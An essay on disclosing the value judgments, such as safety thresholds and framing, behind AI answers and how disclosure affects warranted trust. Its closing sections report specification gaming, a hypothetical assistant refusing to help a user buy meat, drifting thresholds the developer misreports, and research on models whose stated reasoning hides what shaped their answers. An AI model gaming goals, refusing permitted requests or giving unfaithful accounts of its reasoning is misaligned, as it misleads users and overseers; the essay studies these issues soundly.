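# Disclosing the value judgments behind AI answers and its effect on trust

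## Value judgments in answers, and what it means to trust well

In value disclosure, a person, developer or AI system states the value judgments that shaped a claim. A value judgment is a choice that rests partly on evidence and partly on what matters and to whom. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether scientists owe the public such statements. The same question now applies to AI assistants, which people ask about health, money and politics. The hope is that people who know what went into an answer can better judge how much to trust it. But disclosure might also just raise or lower their trust, regardless of how much the answer deserves.

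Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether their plastic water bottle is safe. The bottle is made with a chemical whose health effects researchers dispute, and the assistant, having read the studies, estimates a 1% chance that ordinary use does any harm. It could reply that the bottle is safe, cheap, light and hard to break. Or it could reply that some studies link the chemical to health problems, that scientists still disagree about low doses, and that a steel or glass bottle would avoid the chemical for a little more money. Both replies fit the same reading of the studies, but they would probably lead to different purchases.

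One difference between them is the evidential threshold, which is how much support a claim needs before an answer asserts it. Calling something "safe" requires a cut-off, and no toxicology study contains one. The other difference is the framing choice, which is the selection of terms, comparisons and considerations used to present the question. Whichever consideration a reply opens with, whether health or price and convenience, makes the other read as a caveat. A parent filling the bottle for a baby and a hiker who wants a lighter pack could reasonably want different openings, and more toxicology research would not settle which of them the assistant should have in mind.

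### How sure is sure enough

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument that this risk makes ethical judgment central to research. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic bomb went off, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously framed the question that way.

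A short calculation makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that the bottle does harm. Let *M* be the cost of a missed harm, where the assistant answers "safe" and the bottle hurts someone, and let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, where the assistant warns against a harmless bottle. Correct answers cost nothing. On average, then, answering "safe" costs *p* × *M*, and warning costs (1 − *p*) × *A*. "Safe" is the cheaper answer when *p* × *M* is less than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to

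*p* < *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a missed harm is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The assistant in the example estimates the risk at 1%, so it may call the bottle safe. Given the same studies, somebody who thinks a missed harm is 199 times as bad gets a threshold of 0.5% and should not call it safe. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the assistant could call a bottle safe that had a 49% chance of hurting its owner. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that most people already weigh the two errors unequally, even if they have never put a number on it.

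The rule is an old one in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the probabilities at which a doctor should switch from withholding treatment to testing, and from testing to treating. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gives the simplest case, where the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. Computer scientists know the rule from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where "costs" can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Multiplying them all by the same number changes no decision, so for the bottle only the ratio of *M* to *A* matters. Elkan also noted that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example,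 a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, an assistant may sensibly warn about a bottle that is probably fine.

An assistant has more than two possible replies, since it can also search further or ask what the user will keep in the bottle. Kohn considers the parallel case of a doctor who can order a test, where the single threshold splits into two. As an invented example, suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed harm as 49, and a further search as 0.1, and that the search detects 90% of real harms and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bottles. Kohn's formulas then give a lower threshold at about a 0.5% probability of harm and an upper one at about 14%. The assistant should answer "safe" below the lower threshold, warn above the upper one, and search further in between. So the decision to check first also depends on how these losses are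 weighed.

Values enter through the ratio of the costs, and evidence enters through *p*. An assistant that lowered its estimate from 3% to 1% because plastic bottles are handy would be letting values alter *p* instead of using them to choose a threshold. Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, considers values essential to research but insists on limits of this sort. Values can help a scientist decide when the evidence suffices, but not every role for them is acceptable.

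### Thresholds inside language models

Language models, the systems behind AI assistants, have a confidence threshold for answering, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess on such a test can raise the score but never lower it, so the best threshold is zero. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the test instructions instead. For example, the instructions could say to answer only if more than 90% sure, because a mistake loses nine points and a correct answer earns one.

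The arithmetic behind this is the bottle rule in reverse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty λ. If a model is right with probability *q*, its expected score from answering is *q* − λ(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 49, the model should answer only when it is more than 98% sure, which is as strict as requiring a chance of harm below 2%.

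So whoever sets the penalty makes a value judgment that applies to everyone who uses the model. He and colleagues write that "a fixed penalty represents only one risk preference". Kalai and colleagues would ideally like the penalty to reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The parent and the hiker are a small example of this difficulty.

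One option is to let the user choose how confident a model must be before it answers. He and colleagues trained a small open model to read a confidence target from the prompt and to answer or decline accordingly. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but its accuracy fell short of 90% at the highest setting, so it applied a looser threshold than the one in its instructions.

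Current commercial models often guess. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of the factual questions it cannot answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at their highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the firm's listing for the test, *AA-Omniscience*. These rates are a rough gauge at best. They depend both on how sure a model has to be before it answers and on how well it can tell what it knows, and results on questions about dates or formulas may not carry over to questions about safety. Still, they make it plausible that two assistants with much the same knowledge could differ on whether to commit to an answer about the bottle.

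### The value-free ideal

Rudner's argument opposes the value-free ideal, the view that social, moral and political values should play no part in judging whether a factual claim is supported. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts that Max Weber argued for a version of this ideal. It is appealing because if scientists let their politics decide what counts as proven, people with other politics have little reason to believe them.

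The ideal allows values to influence the choice of what to study and to set ethical limits on experiments. Douglas argues that it fails at the last step, when a researcher has the data and must decide whether they are enough. Fields have conventions for this, but they differ. Some accept a 5% risk of a false positive, others 1% or 10%, and a scientist who follows a convention still has to judge whether it suits the case. Scientific virtues such as simplicity and predictive power help scientists gauge how strong the evidence is, but they don't settle whether it is strong enough. In Douglas's example, a scientist finds a new virus that might cause a pandemic. Reporting it too late may let it spread, and reporting it too early may bring needless restrictions.

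One defense of the value-free ideal is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the accepting and rejecting to others. The assistant would then reply only "1%". Rudner answered that settling on 1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Some remain unconvinced and still defend the ideal. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can justify its thresholds by scientific standards alone. They argue that a statistical cut-off helps researchers judge whether a pattern in the data is real, while accepting a theory depends on many kinds of evidence that rule out the alternatives. They think bringing in social values would invite wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people disagree about the values too.

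How this dispute is settled matters little for AI answers. Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish scientific acceptance from practical decisions, and they recognise a narrower form of the inductive-risk argument, for claims that have foreseeable practical consequences and where withholding judgment is undesirable. Even then, they think the argument troubles the ideal only in policy advice and perhaps in science done in a hurry. An assistant that tells someone whether to drink from a bottle is giving practical advice, so its answer needs a threshold that takes account of consequences, even if a toxicology journal could do without one.

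### Trust, and trust that fits

Trust is the user's willingness to take the assistant's word. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the assistant deserve trust, such as competence, reliability, honesty and good will. Trust is warranted only when the assistant deserves it and the user has good reasons for giving it. A user who believes an excellent assistant only because its prose is fluent lacks good reasons, and is lucky that the assistant deserves the trust.

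How much users trust an assistant and how much they should trust it can move in opposite directions. Suppose the developer gets complaints about nagging and quietly relaxes the threshold, so the assistant now calls a product safe at any estimated risk below 10%. The replies become shorter and more confident. Users like them and trust the assistant more, but the word "safe" is now less reliable for anyone who would draw the line at 2%.

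Suppose the developer keeps the 2% threshold, but the assistant adds that it calls a product safe when it estimates the chance of harm to be below 2%, and that some people would want a stricter limit. A user who had taken "safe" to mean "proven harmless" may well be disappointed and trust the assistant a little less. The user's remaining trust is better warranted than before, because the user now understands what the assistant meant by "safe".

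Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it, and it may not match how trustworthy people rate the source. Someone who thinks poorly of AI assistants may still throw away a bottle after an assistant warns about it, because a new one is cheap. Someone else may rate the assistant highly in a survey but keep drinking from the bottle out of habit. Experiments on disclosure sometimes measure the rating and sometimes the behaviour, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

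An average of either kind can also hide whether users follow sound answers more often than bad ones. Suppose 100 users get a sound answer about the bottle, another 100 get a bad one, and 80 in each group follow the answer they get. After the developer adds a disclosure, 70 follow the sound answer and 40 follow the bad one. Overall reliance has fallen from 80% to 55%, but it is much better placed because users now follow the sound answer more often than the bad one. If 55 in each group had followed the answer, the average would be the same, but the disclosure would only have made users warier.

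### Two places to disclose

A developer can state value judgments in documents about the system. The developer might write, for example, that the assistant calls a consumer product safe only if the chance of harm is below 2%, or that it puts health ahead of cost unless the user asks otherwise. One such statement covers millions of answers, and outsiders can compare it with what the assistant does. But the person asking about the bottle will probably never read the document, and it is unlikely to mention this particular chemical.

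The other place to disclose a value judgment is the answer itself. An in-answer flag is a sentence or mark saying that a particular framing, term or threshold is contested, like the added sentence about the 2% limit. Users see it when they are making a decision, and it concerns the claim they are reading. But people want short replies, so the assistant has to choose which of its many judgments to flag, and that choice is also a value judgment. The model that made the judgment usually writes the flag too. If it states a threshold of 2% but in practice calls bottles safe at 5%, the flag will mislead the users who read it most carefully.

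## How openness is supposed to make value influence legitimate

Philosophers of science developed the main argument for value disclosure with scientists in mind. It rests on autonomy, which here means people's ability to make decisions by their own values. In outline it runs:

1. Experts cannot give useful advice without making value judgments.
2. Their values therefore steer the people who rely on the advice, and those people never chose the values.
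3. If the experts disclose their value judgments, people can notice them, object to them or correct for them.
4. So disclosed influence respects people's autonomy in a way that hidden influence does not.

### Steering people without their knowledge

Rudner's and Douglas's arguments about thresholds support the claim that experts can't avoid value judgments. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, show how hard avoiding them is even for scientists who try. In 2013, 18 journal editors attacked what they took to be the European Commission's plans for regulating endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. In the title of an editorial replying to them, 41 scientists declared that science and policy "must not be mixed". But the scientists also called it reasonable to assume that evidence of harm in animals applies to people, because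 the opposite assumption would be "unworkable". Elliott and Resnik point out that this is a value judgment. Waiting for human studies would prevent some false alarms, but it would leave people exposed in the meantime and could miss diseases that are rare or slow to appear.

Definitions can matter as much as thresholds. According to *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (Elliott, 2019), the US Environmental Protection Agency defined an endocrine disruptor in the mid-1990s as a substance that interferes with hormones, while the European Union and the World Health Organization required that it also harm health. Given the same data, a chemical that altered hormones without proven harm would be an endocrine disruptor under the first definition but not the second.

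These judgments affect people who have never heard of them. For example, regulators who have only animal data must choose a safety factor, such as 10, 100 or 1,000, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. If the highest harmless dose in rats were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people could be 5 milligrams, 0.5 or 0.05. Elliott notes that the choice favors either health or economic development. A shopper who reads that a product is "within the safe limit" relies on that choice, probably without knowing anyone made it.

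Being influenced by other people's values isn't wrong in itself, and friends influence each other this way all the time. The complaint is that the shopper mistakes a preference for a finding, and so has no reason to ask whether they share that preference.

### Noticing, objecting and backtracking

Disclosure can help in several ways, some of which require much more of the discloser than others. The least it can do is warn people that they might have reached a different conclusion, which Elliott thinks even partial openness does. Douglas hopes people will go further and use the information to find experts who share their values, and who therefore make the judgments they would make themselves if they had the expertise.

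The most ambitious idea is backtracking, which means tracing a conclusion back to its value assumptions and replacing them with one's own. McKaughan and Elliott (2013), in *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, proposed it for scientists, who cannot avoid framing the findings they present. They recommend that scientists point out a frame's weaknesses, prevent misunderstandings, separate well-supported findings from speculative ones and mention the main alternative frames. Readers can then get back to facts that hardly anyone disputes and see how the frame relates to their own values.

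To backtrack, a user needs the assistant's evidence as well as its values. In the earlier bottle example, suppose the assistant estimates a 1% chance of harm and calls a product safe below 2%. If it discloses both numbers, a user whose own threshold is 0.5% can keep the estimate, replace the threshold and conclude that the bottle is not safe enough. If it says only that the bottle is safe and that its threshold is 2%, the user can tell that the estimated risk is below 2% but not whether it is below 0.5%, and so can't redo the judgment.

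Metzen (2025), in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, finds four separate arguments for openness in this literature. Openness might help people choose experts whose values don't clash with theirs, show that values entered the work in a legitimate way, keep advisers politically neutral, or let critics correct mistakes. Douglas combines at least three of these arguments. Metzen argues that they require different kinds of openness, from releasing information to explaining it and answering criticism. A list of values may be enough to help people choose an expert, but critics can correct mistakes only if the expert listens and responds.

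The argument from autonomy starts with a tension that McKaughan and Elliott describe. People expect experts to stick to the facts, so that others can make up their own minds, but also to interpret those facts. Disclosure is meant to let experts do both. Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, adds that hiding values to keep people's trust treats those people as a means to an end. Douglas gives the example of tobacco companies that funded research into other causes of smoking-related disease to confuse doctors and the public. This strategy would hardly have worked if the companies had disclosed their aim.

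In *From persuading science skeptics to promoting scientific empowerment*, Toomey and Elliott go further and argue that scientists should stop trying to persuade skeptics. They think persuasion neglects people's values, and that scientists should instead help people gain ability and agency of their own.

### Openness as evidence of trustworthiness

Intemann also gives an argument that depends less on how people use the information. Warranted trust requires good reasons, and openness about values could provide evidence for each of her four conditions of trustworthiness: competence (being in a position to know), reliability (following sound standards), honesty, and good will toward the public or the people affected.

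A toxicologist who admits to being no authority on how much risk a family should accept shows competence by recognizing the limits of their expertise. Stating an assumption bears on reliability, because inviting others to examine it is some evidence that the expert isn't dogmatic. The link to honesty is the most direct, since an honest expert whose values shaped a claim would presumably say so. An expert who explains that a safety judgment gave priority to vulnerable patients shows good will toward them. Even people who reject that priority can see that the expert has left them free to decide for themselves.

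The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often trustworthy experts disclose than untrustworthy ones. Suppose that half of 100 advisers deserve trust, and that 80% of those who deserve it disclose their value judgments, as do 40% of those who don't. Then 40 trustworthy and 20 untrustworthy advisers disclose, so an adviser who discloses has a two-in-three chance of deserving trust, up from one in two. But if a law makes all 100 disclose, the chance goes back to one in two. Disclosing then no longer helps people tell who deserves trust, so they have to judge by what the advisers disclose and whether it holds up.

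AI assistants are closer to the second case. A developer can train an assistant to add a line about its threshold to every answer, and the assistant will add it whether or not it applies that threshold. The line is therefore weak evidence of honesty or goodwill until somebody checks it against the assistant's behavior.

Intemann asks experts to state only the value judgments that could foreseeably change what people decide. On a toxic substance, for example, they should say that they might be wrong and whether they worried more about harming health or about overregulating. Intemann accepts that some people will withdraw trust when they shouldn't, but expects hidden values to do more damage in the long run.

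### Schroeder's alternative

Schroeder (2021), in *Democratic Values*, thinks disclosure usually can't justify trust and that scientists should instead work from different values. Schroeder's notion of trust is less demanding than Intemann's: a result deserves trust if it is reasonable to act on it. Knowing an expert's values helps people judge this only if they can tell how those values changed the result. If they can't, disclosure serves only as a warning and often gives them a reason for distrust.

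If a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than sexual misconduct, readers can easily see the alternative and roughly how it would change the statistics. This is much harder with the Global Burden of Disease Study, a large comparison of health losses around the world. Its 1996 release gave less weight to future health losses, and more to losses in the middle years of life than to those of infants or the elderly. It attributed 10.5% of the total burden to psychiatric conditions, a figure that falls to 5.6% without these two weightings. The study acknowledged both as value judgments, but Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the results. If each had only two options, ten of them would give 1,024 possible versions of the study, and no ordinary reader could work out which one matched their own values.

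Schroeder also considers whether people should look for scientists who share their values. This could work even when people can't follow the methods, but they rarely know what values influenced a study. And if environmentalists and industrialists each had their own science, both sides could dismiss plain errors as differences in values.

Schroeder proposes that scientists use democratic values, meaning roughly those of the public or its representatives, for their headline results. Surveys, referendums or citizens' deliberations could establish what these values are, and scientific societies would do most of that work. Political philosophy would then help to "filter" out illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and to "launder" values that are unrefined or rest on factual errors. If the public splits into two camps, each camp's values may count as democratic. Scientists could still publish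 a second analysis that uses their own values.

Readers would then need to know only that a study was competent and followed these rules. Two competent scientists should reach about the same headline result whatever their politics, so a disagreement would point to a mistake. People who disliked the values would at least have had a say in them, as they do with laws they voted against.

Schroeder raises the hardest case for this view. A study that uses democratic values finds that a pesticide poses no health risk, but Sally is far more cautious about her health than most people. Schroeder thinks she should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but can reasonably decline to rely on the study when deciding what to spray in her own garden. She might look for a second analysis by more cautious scientists. Schroeder also suggests that people who lose on one issue will usually win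 on others, and that democratic principles may require extra weight for the values of groups that society has excluded. These replies soften Sally's complaint, but Schroeder admits that they don't remove it.

Many questions people ask an assistant are like Sally's question about her garden, and the democratic view is weakest on these. But assistants may also need that view less. Schroeder grants that giving everyone science done according to their own values would in a sense be better, and rejects this mainly as impractical. Nobody can rerun a toxicology study for each gardener, but an assistant that already has a risk estimate can apply Sally's threshold to it in a sentence. This wouldn't help with values embedded deep in the underlying studies.

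### Whether disclosure is necessary or enough

Schroeder and Intemann disagree less than they seem to. An expert's openness can be good evidence of honesty even if it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Democratic values don't remove the need for disclosure. Schroeder says the two are fully compatible, and that the public currently has no reason to assume scientists use democratic values.

It does not seem necessary to tell every reader about the value judgments behind an answer. Readers don't need to be told, for example, that a drug company worries more about poisoning patients than about wasting a batch. Elliott notes that American and European risk assessments usually err on the side of overestimating the danger of industrial chemicals, because those societies give public health a high priority. Shoppers can benefit from that policy without having read about it. But somebody has to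 be able to look up the rule and check that the assessors followed it. Otherwise, no one could tell whether the assessors were applying a public standard or their own preferences.

Disclosure isn't enough to make value influence legitimate either. Suppose a developer announced that its assistant gives half weight to harm to people over 70 when deciding what to call safe. Users could notice this and correct for it, but most would still think it wrong. Douglas, who favors openness, also holds that values must never decide the result in advance. A scientist who openly kept demanding more evidence against an unwelcome conclusion would still be doing bad science.

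Elliott treats transparency as one of three rules of thumb and considers none of them strictly necessary or sufficient. Critics who dislike how a team analyzed its data can reanalyze it, but those who dislike what the team collected will probably need a new study, so it helps if the original choices reflected broad social priorities. Because people disagree about those priorities, Elliott also wants scientists to discuss them with the people affected. These discussions can't cover every technical detail and will leave some people unhappy, and those people need disclosure to know what to challenge.

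### One assistant for people who disagree

A company with one assistant and millions of users can't match everyone's values, so developers often train models on average human preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that people often call this averaging democratic even though it hides legitimate differences. If half of users want a threshold of 0.5% and half want 5%, the average is 2.75%, which none of them wanted. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and holds that a single system cannot be fair to many stakeholders at once.

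Surveying users wouldn't settle which values an AI assistant should use. Schroeder's *The Limits of Democratizing Science* (2022) leaves open which population should count when work matters internationally, and that question arises from the start for an assistant used worldwide. Schroeder also raises the case of a scientist who consults the public and finds its values morally unacceptable. A company that found its users' values unacceptable would have to decide which ones to filter out, and that decision would be its own value judgment, which would also need disclosing.

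The company could instead accommodate its users' different values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes models that present the whole range of defensible answers, and others that let users or deployers choose a perspective within safe limits. Sally could then set her own threshold. But she gains nothing if the deployer is a shop that sells pesticide and it chooses the perspective for her.

If users can't choose, it matters whether they can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that won't help its user buy meat. They argue that this is not coercion if the user can easily buy the meat alone or through another assistant, just as a local supermarket doesn't coerce anyone by selling only vegan food. It could become coercive if that assistant were the standard way to shop. They doubt that a public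 vote would automatically justify the restriction, because the voting rules also need justifying and the values everyone can agree on may be too thin to guide an assistant. They suggest combining expert judgment with public input and preventing monopolies, especially of systems that all have the same values.

However, alternatives do little for people who don't know they need one. Users notice when an assistant refuses to buy meat, but those who read "this bottle is safe" can't see that another assistant would have used a different threshold for safety, so they have no reason to try it. Competition therefore works much better with disclosure when the value judgment is in a threshold or in how an answer is framed.

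Disclosure also helps critics challenge a model's values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate these values more easily when developers train the model on written principles than when they rely on many separate ratings by paid workers. This debate has no effect, however, unless the company has to respond to it.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns of "publication without constraint", where a company publishes rules that barely affect what it does. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power hold it rightfully. Published rules can strengthen that belief even with few other safeguards. Abiri cites research in China in which the form of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If AI users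 react similarly, a published list of values could make them more accepting of a company's choices without giving them more say. Abiri therefore wants public institutions to write the most important rules, in language ordinary people can understand, and wants people to have access to an impartial review and a remedy.

Disclosure has some use even without an alternative or a way to object, because people can give an answer less weight or ask a doctor. It is much less useful when the assistant controls access to the doctor. Suppose a health insurer lets customers reach a nurse only through its assistant, and publishes the level of risk at which the assistant will connect them. A customer who thinks that level is too high knows why the assistant won't connect them, but still can't reach a nurse. The insurer has been honest, but to make its threshold legitimate for that customer, it would also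 have to offer another route to a nurse or a review that could change the decision.

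## What a disclosure can say and what a reader can do with it

People need specific information to challenge a threshold or replace it with their own. A user would learn nothing about the plastic bottle from the statement "Our assistant reflects our values." Philosophical work on machine learning distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what the discloser reveals, and each would add something different to the answer about the bottle.

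Epistemic transparency covers the evidence, its uncertainties and how the evidence supports the conclusion. The assistant would add that it estimates a 1% chance of harm and that researchers disagree about the effects of low doses. Retrospective value transparency covers the values that led to a choice. The developer would explain that it set the limit for "safe" at 2% because it considers a missed harm 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Prospective value transparency covers the values people would serve by relying on the answer. The assistant would add that the answer "safe" suits people who will accept a small risk for a cheap, light bottle, and that a parent who wants to avoid even small risks might prefer a steel one.

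Epistemic transparency is appealing because it leaves the value judgments to the user. Ideally, an expert would do the analysis in every reasonable way and report what each version implies. But even the bottle answer depends on too many choices for that, such as which studies to count and how to convert doses from rats to people. Describing the uncertainty precisely can also require technical terms that few users know, and experts can't always put their know-how into words.

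A developer's motive for a choice may not reveal how the choice affects users, so the two kinds of value transparency may give users different information. Suppose the developer chose the 2% limit because its lawyers feared lawsuits. Users who wonder whose interests the developer puts first should know this, but the limit might still suit them. Sometimes the developer has no motive to report. If a model learned to guess because of how popular tests are scored, its developer may never have decided that guessing was worth the errors. The developer could still tell users that the model often answers when unsure, which suits people who can easily check the answers.

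People also use systems in ways their designers never planned. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* mentions a system that learned to classify pastries and was later used to identify cancer cells. A patient couldn't learn from the designers' reasons for their original choices how the system balances missed cancers against false alarms. Prospective transparency could provide that information, but someone would first have to work out the likely effects of the new use and describe them in words that users understand the same way. This is hard because people mean different things by words like "health" and "fairness".

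### Available, understandable and answerable

How much a disclosure helps also depends on how the developer provides it. Metzen uses "mere transparency" to mean making information available to anyone who looks for it. A developer could do this by stating the 2% limit on page 140 of a technical document. Metzen's example is the British government, which published the membership and minutes of its scientific advisory group after critics complained of secrecy early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

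"Publicity", in Metzen's sense, means that the intended audience can easily understand the information. People should also be able to judge the information's status, for example whether a claim rests on evidence or speculation. The assistant might explain that about one in 50 products at the limit would do harm. It should also make clear that the limit is the developer's choice, not a finding of toxicology.

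Mere transparency is sometimes enough. Metzen describes a city manager planning for floods who receives two projections. One includes worst-case scenarios and might lead to expensive defenses that the city never needs, while the other covers only plausible scenarios and supports a cheaper plan. If the experts state which priorities each projection fits, the manager can choose between them without understanding the climate modeling. An assistant could likewise give one answer about the bottle for people who want to avoid small risks and another for people who don't mind them.

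"Accountability" means that people can object and the expert has to take their objections seriously. It can involve sanctions, but philosophers who write about scientific experts usually mean only that experts justify their claims and respond to criticism. A chat assistant replies to every objection within seconds, but its reply normally affects only that conversation. If 10,000 parents object that 2% is too lax for baby bottles, the assistant can agree with each of them and still give the next parent the same answer. Only the developer can change the limit for everyone, so accountability requires a way to reach the developer.

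Metzen builds on a taxonomy by Elliott with eight dimensions of transparency, including its purpose, audience, content and dangers. For AI answers, the timing and source of a disclosure are especially useful to consider. A user who learns about the 2% limit after buying the bottle can do less with that information. The disclosure could come from the developer, which knows what it intended; the model, which produced the answer; or an outside tester, who may know best how the model behaves. Their disclosures could give three different thresholds for the same assistant.

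### Decoding "safe"

Suppose an assistant gives only verdicts. It says "safe" when it estimates a chance of harm below 2% and "not shown to be safe" otherwise, and the developer publishes this rule. A hiker who accepts any risk below 10% and a parent who accepts only risks below 1% both read its answers.

| The assistant's verdict | Estimated risk | The hiker (limit 10%) | The parent (limit 1%) |
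|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Below 2% | Acceptable | Can't tell |
| "Not shown to be safe" | 2% or more | Can't tell | Not acceptable |

The hiker can accept "safe" because any risk below 2% is also below the hiker's limit of 10%. But "not shown to be safe" could mean a risk of 3%, which the hiker would accept, or 40%, which the hiker wouldn't. The parent can reject anything "not shown to be safe", since that always means a risk above the parent's limit, but can't rely on "safe", which could mean 0.1% or 1.9%.

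Readers can adopt the verdict "safe" if their own limit is at least as high as the assistant's limit of 2%, and "not shown to be safe" if their limit is no higher. Only readers whose limit is exactly 2% can adopt both. Publishing the limit still helps, because without it "safe" could mean below 0.1% or below 30%, and readers wouldn't know which verdicts to adopt. But it doesn't let them convert the verdicts they can't adopt to their own standard.

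They could make a better guess if they knew how often each level of risk occurs. Suppose the assistant has assessed 1,000 products and estimates the risk at below 1% for 900 of them, between 1% and 2% for 40, between 2% and 10% for another 40, and above 10% for the last 20. It calls 940 products "safe", and 900 of these, or about 96%, meet the parent's limit, so the parent would seldom go wrong by trusting that label. It calls the other 60 "not shown to be safe", but 40 of these meet the hiker's limit, so a hiker who avoided all 60 would usually be rejecting an acceptable product. However, readers can't work out these counts from the published threshold, and even with the counts they couldn't tell which products are the exceptions.

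The simplest remedy is to give the estimate along with the verdict. If a number seems like too much detail, the assistant could sort products into three risk bands (below 1%, 1% to 10%, and above 10%). That would work for both the parent and the hiker, but a reader with a limit of 5% couldn't tell whether a product in the middle band met it.

The estimate doesn't solve every problem. If the studies are compatible with any risk from 0.2% to 4%, the parent learns little from a best guess of 1%. "Not shown to be safe" can also describe a chemical with strong evidence against it or a new one that hardly anyone has studied, and readers might want to treat these differently. And the estimate doesn't help if the reader and the assistant disagree about what counts as harm. If the assistant counts only disease and the reader also counts changes in hormone levels, the reader can't work out their own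 answer from the assistant's estimate, whatever threshold they use.

### Values the developer can't report

A published threshold is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its own system. Values can enter a machine learning system when designers formulate the problem, when they balance different kinds of error, and when the system finds a solution they didn't intend. Developers can reliably report only the values that enter when they formulate the problem.

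To formulate a problem, designers turn a vague goal into something a computer can optimize. An employer who wants software to find good job applicants, for example, has to define "good". Teamwork is hard to measure, and managers' ratings of it may reflect prejudice, so the designers might use sales figures instead, although these cover only part of what the employer wants. Retrospective disclosure works fairly well for such choices because the designers made them deliberately and knew the alternatives, so they can usually explain them if somebody asks. In the bottle example, the developer could explain that it told the assistant to consider health before price, and why.

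Inductive risk is harder to disclose. Designers can say how heavily they penalized false alarms and missed harms during training, but the errors people suffer also depend on the data. For example, the designers of a system that selected patients for extra care used past health spending to represent medical need. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients, so the system underestimated their needs. An honest account of the designers' motives wouldn't have revealed this, and neither would an ordinary accuracy test, which would have treated spending as the correct answer. Someone had to compare the system's choices with separate data on how ill the patients were.

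Specification gaming means satisfying a goal as literally stated, but in a way its designers didn't want. One game-playing program learned to crash the game just before losing. A system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant ones were more likely to appear next to a ruler in the training photographs. These failures are obvious once someone points them out, but a system could also settle on a reasonable reading of its goal that the designers never considered.

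A bottle assistant's risk threshold could drift from the one its developer intended without any visible failure. Suppose the developer wants the assistant to be cautious about chemicals but trains it partly on users' ratings, and users prefer short, confident replies. The assistant might gradually learn to say "safe" at estimated risks of up to 5%, while the developer sincerely but wrongly reports a limit of 2%. Retrospective disclosure fails here because nobody chose the value that shaped the answer. Prospective disclosure could still work, but only after somebody notices that the threshold has moved.

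### Asking the model

When the developer doesn't know what shaped an answer, the model's own explanation may reveal it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any of them will give reasons when asked. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary by task and model.

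A common test is to change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions what was changed. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment that did this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four.

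Models do better on ordinary questions than on tests with planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports tests in which models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of this unfaithful reasoning reached 13% in one production model, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These tests can detect the problem only when a model's answers contradict each other, so they cannot detect a slanted answer to a single question.

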